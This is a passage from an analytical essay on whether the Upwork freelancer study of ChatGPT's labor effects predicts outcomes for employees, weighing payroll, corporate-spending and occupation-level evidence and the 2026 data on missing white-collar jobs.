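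Researchers mostly cite the freelancer study as evidence that AI replaces workers. Qiao and colleagues list it among studies that found displacement, then use their own data on web developers to argue that AI can also help workers. The OpenAI and Upwork economists cite it as evidence of "demand-side disruptions" and pair it with work by Yiu, Seamans and Raj on how freelancers adapt.

Siddiq and Zhang cite Hui's study for the general decline in exposed occupations, which they also find in their own data, and for the larger losses among top workers, which they connect to commoditization. When they cite the larger losses, they leave out the study's qualifier "suggestive".

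## Whether freelancers show what will happen to other workers

Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers in exposed occupations were still losing ground in early 2026. Many more people do similar work as employees. For them, the Upwork result matters only if it has external validity, meaning that what holds in one setting also holds in others. The usual case for this treats freelancers as an early warning, and it needs three premises:

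- Freelance hiring adjusts to AI sooner than ordinary hiring because the contracts are short.
- The tasks that clients buy on platforms resemble the tasks inside ordinary jobs.
- Employers will respond as platform clients did once AI use spreads.

### The authors' own position

Hui and his coauthors rely on the point about short contracts. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui told Koziatek in 2023, so one would expect new technology to have "a more immediate effect" there.

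Hui and colleagues are more careful about extending their findings from freelancers to employees. They warn only that the size of the effect may differ in ordinary jobs, where people stay longer, employers bundle many tasks together, and firms have stronger reasons to hire skilled workers. They expect AI to spread to sectors it has not yet touched, and they write that the effects "could grow and become more pervasive in the long run". They also note that companies may reorganize around AI and workers may change jobs or learn new skills, which could counteract this growth.

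In their Brookings article, they go further and "conjecture" that the declines may accelerate and spread across occupations. For writers, this conjecture extrapolates from a trend of only five months. They also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) as a sign that AI can substitute for professional teamwork, not just for isolated tasks. But such an experiment tests what AI can do, not whether a company then employs fewer people.

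Hui and his coauthors also describe the declines on Upwork as generally at least as large as the effects of other shocks, citing studies of minimum wages, noncompete agreements, unions, industrial robots and the mechanization of telephone exchanges. The robot research covered whole local labor markets, so a similar percentage there means far more jobs. In a town with 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 are freelance writers, a 5% loss of work among the writers is equivalent to 50 jobs, while a 5% loss across the town is 5,000 jobs. A town-wide figure also counts people who lose one job and find another as employed, while the Upwork data record only the loss. And because the effect of robots depends on how many companies install, and the effect of a minimum wage on how high it is, neither has a single size to compare with the effect of ChatGPT's release.

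The comparison also depends on the assumption that work lost on Upwork was lost altogether. Hui and his coauthors cite 2017 evidence from the economist John Horton, which suggests that freelancers rarely use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. This makes it less likely that the missing work moved elsewhere. However, Horton's evidence predates ChatGPT, which gave writers a new reason to look for clients elsewhere. His evidence also weakens the early-warning argument. If companies don't treat online freelancers and other workers as interchangeable, how they drop freelancers is a poorer guide to how they will treat other workers.

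### Short contracts and new hires

An Upwork client makes a new hiring decision for every project, while an employer makes one only when somebody leaves or the company grows. Dismissing employees is also slow and costly, so if AI reduces the demand for them, the effect should appear first among job seekers.

The best evidence that AI is also affecting workers other than freelancers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% in relative terms, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The adjustment came mainly through the number of jobs rather than pay, and it was concentrated in occupations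 where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

The result held when the researchers left out technology firms and when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. The second check is useful here because most work on Upwork is remote, and readers might otherwise suspect that only remote work is at risk.

The payroll study supports the idea that AI affects the most flexible hiring first, but it is less clear that AI caused the drop. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings declined more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year, so something else probably started the decline. The controls that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used can account for a company that cuts staff in all occupations, but not for a slump in exposed occupations at every company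 at once. They describe their results as "consistent with" an effect of generative AI on entry-level workers.

The same Brookings article describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Their finding doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the survey's sample is too small for much detail on narrow age groups, and a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to be counted under.

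Any claim that freelancers are just the first workers to be affected is also hard to disprove, because if employees have not suffered similar losses, its supporters can always reply that they will later. Hui and colleagues give no date by which employees should have been affected. Stable employment four years after ChatGPT's release is therefore evidence against the claim only for someone who expected a decline by now.

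### Tasks sold separately and tasks inside a job

In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues value freelance platforms as a fast-moving market with high turnover and little regulation. But they caution that these platforms cover only a small part of the labor market and, because most of the work is done under short contracts with individuals, largely leave out teams and firms.

For example, a publisher that pays a freelance copyeditor per document can stop ordering once ChatGPT corrects text well enough. A staff editor also corrects text, but spends most of the week planning books, meeting authors and commissioning work, which the publisher still needs someone to do.

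The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make this argument in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* discusses the book alongside radiology. Ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. AI is now common in medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is aging. Radiologists also check patient histories, judge how urgent a case is and sign off on reports.

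But bundling is better at preserving an occupation than at preserving the number of jobs in it. If ten editors each spend 30% of their time on corrections and ChatGPT takes over that work, the publisher can divide the rest among seven. It could reach that number without layoffs by not replacing the next three who leave. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* puts 18% of US jobs at relatively high short-term risk of automation and another 24% in occupations that may shrink even though people remain necessary for key tasks. These figures are projections by a company that sells AI, not measured losses.

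Freelancers may also lose work because employees now do it themselves. The staff editors, with ChatGPT and some hours to spare, might make the corrections that the publisher used to send to freelancers. Losses on Upwork would then be a poor warning for employees, who would be taking over the work. John Burn-Murdoch describes a similar case in his April 2026 *Financial Times* column, *What the AI 'jobpocalypse' narrative misses*. Spreadsheets were catastrophic for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, but the number of accountants and financial analysts grew rapidly.

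The studies also differ on who loses. On Upwork, a strong track record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost the most. In the payroll data, employment held steady among experienced workers and fell among the youngest. Bundling could explain this. An experienced employee often supervises others and deals with clients, while an experienced freelancer may sell the same product as a beginner at a higher price. The comparison is rough because one study groups people by age and the other by their record on a website. Hui and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether highly skilled freelancers on Upwork would count as highly skilled in the general population. Still, the contrast is a good reason to doubt that platform work is similar enough to ordinary jobs to predict which employees are at risk. The similarity may be closest for junior staff, whose managers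 often give them work in separate pieces.

### How companies have responded so far

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looks at the companies that buy freelance work. Stevens works at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, and used its customers' spending records from 2021 to 2025. The paper covers what companies spent on Upwork, Fiverr and five similar marketplaces, and what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Despite its title, it does not cover employees on company payrolls.

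Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these companies' spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. But AI's share rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell, so most of the spending on AI can't have replaced spending on freelancers from these sites.

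To estimate how much was, Stevens compared companies by how heavily they had relied on the marketplaces before ChatGPT. Among the heaviest users, the freelance share of spending fell by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and the AI share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens concludes that these companies spent an extra 3 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. Among somewhat less dependent companies, the figure was 30 cents. (Stevens also reports a 20- to 25-fold saving, which would correspond to 4 or 5 cents rather than 3.)

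The 3-cent figure probably understates the cost of replacing a freelancer. Stevens notes that it omits the engineers and infrastructure a company may need to use AI in-house. The heaviest users were chosen because they devoted at least 75% of their spending to freelance marketplaces in a single quarter. Companies chosen this way would tend to spend a smaller share later even without AI, and their freelance share had been significantly higher in late 2021. Some may have given the work to employees. The paper adds to the evidence that clients buy less freelance work as they adopt AI, but it can't show that they treat their own staff the same way. Stevens does not claim that AI will reduce employment overall.

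Studies of whole occupations give less support to the idea that employers are following platform clients. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a study in Denmark found effects smaller than 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the Danish study and an American one, and neither found a clear link between AI and overall employment. In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio reports that UK employment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI has grown by 5% to 10% since ChatGPT came out, depending on how exposure is measured.

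Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure to AI in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* using records of what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, rather than judgments of which tasks AI could do in theory. They compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment in the most exposed ones, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023. The decline was steepest among low earners, and top earners saw no significant effect. If this is right, employers may be responding through pay, unlike on Upwork, where writers got fewer jobs at about the same price. The result also fits poorly with the payroll study, which found that employers adjusted the number of young workers more than their pay.

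Burn-Murdoch, who warned in 2023 that gig work is not representative of white-collar work, now reports that the occupations most exposed to AI are "as likely to have grown as to have shrunk". He gives several reasons why a machine's ability to do a task does not determine what happens to employment. When software made programmers more productive, demand for software grew even faster, and employment in web development grew too. Regulation and insurance in effect prohibit fully automated radiology. Some effects are also indirect. Bank tellers' jobs survived the cash machine, but mobile banking later removed much of the reason to visit a branch.

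His finding weakens the prediction that exposed occupations will generally shrink. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, because those occupations might have grown faster without it. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* puts employment in the professions closest to the AI boom, including engineers, software developers and data scientists, about 730,000 jobs above trend. But AI companies and their suppliers may have hired many of these people, which would not help copywriters.

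### The missing white-collar jobs

The most recent evidence of a broad slowdown comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to help workers adapt to AI, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

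The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report described by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap arose from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

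Slower hiring could mean that employers are responding to AI as Upwork clients did, but by opening fewer vacancies instead of offering fewer project contracts. It could also be the result of an earlier hiring spree. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the fall in office employment to companies correcting their overhiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations, as well as to automation.

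The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for the start of the decline. Employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Supporters of the early-warning argument assume that ordinary employment adjusts slowly, so they can hardly attribute an immediate turning point to ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that month. AI could still have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. Output in these sectors kept growing while employment fell, which is consistent with that explanation but also with companies cutting workers they hadn't needed.

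The size of the gap depends on the trend used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 through 2026 and estimated that about 3 million jobs were missing, twice the November figure. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same jobs, but both compare current jobs with a pre-pandemic trend. The freelancer study has the better design in this respect because its comparison group comes from the same site and the same months.

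Hiring may also be about to recover. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the US job openings rate rose to 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services, which people consider among the fields most vulnerable to AI, led the increase. But the hiring rate held steady that month, so the additional openings had not yet led to faster hiring.
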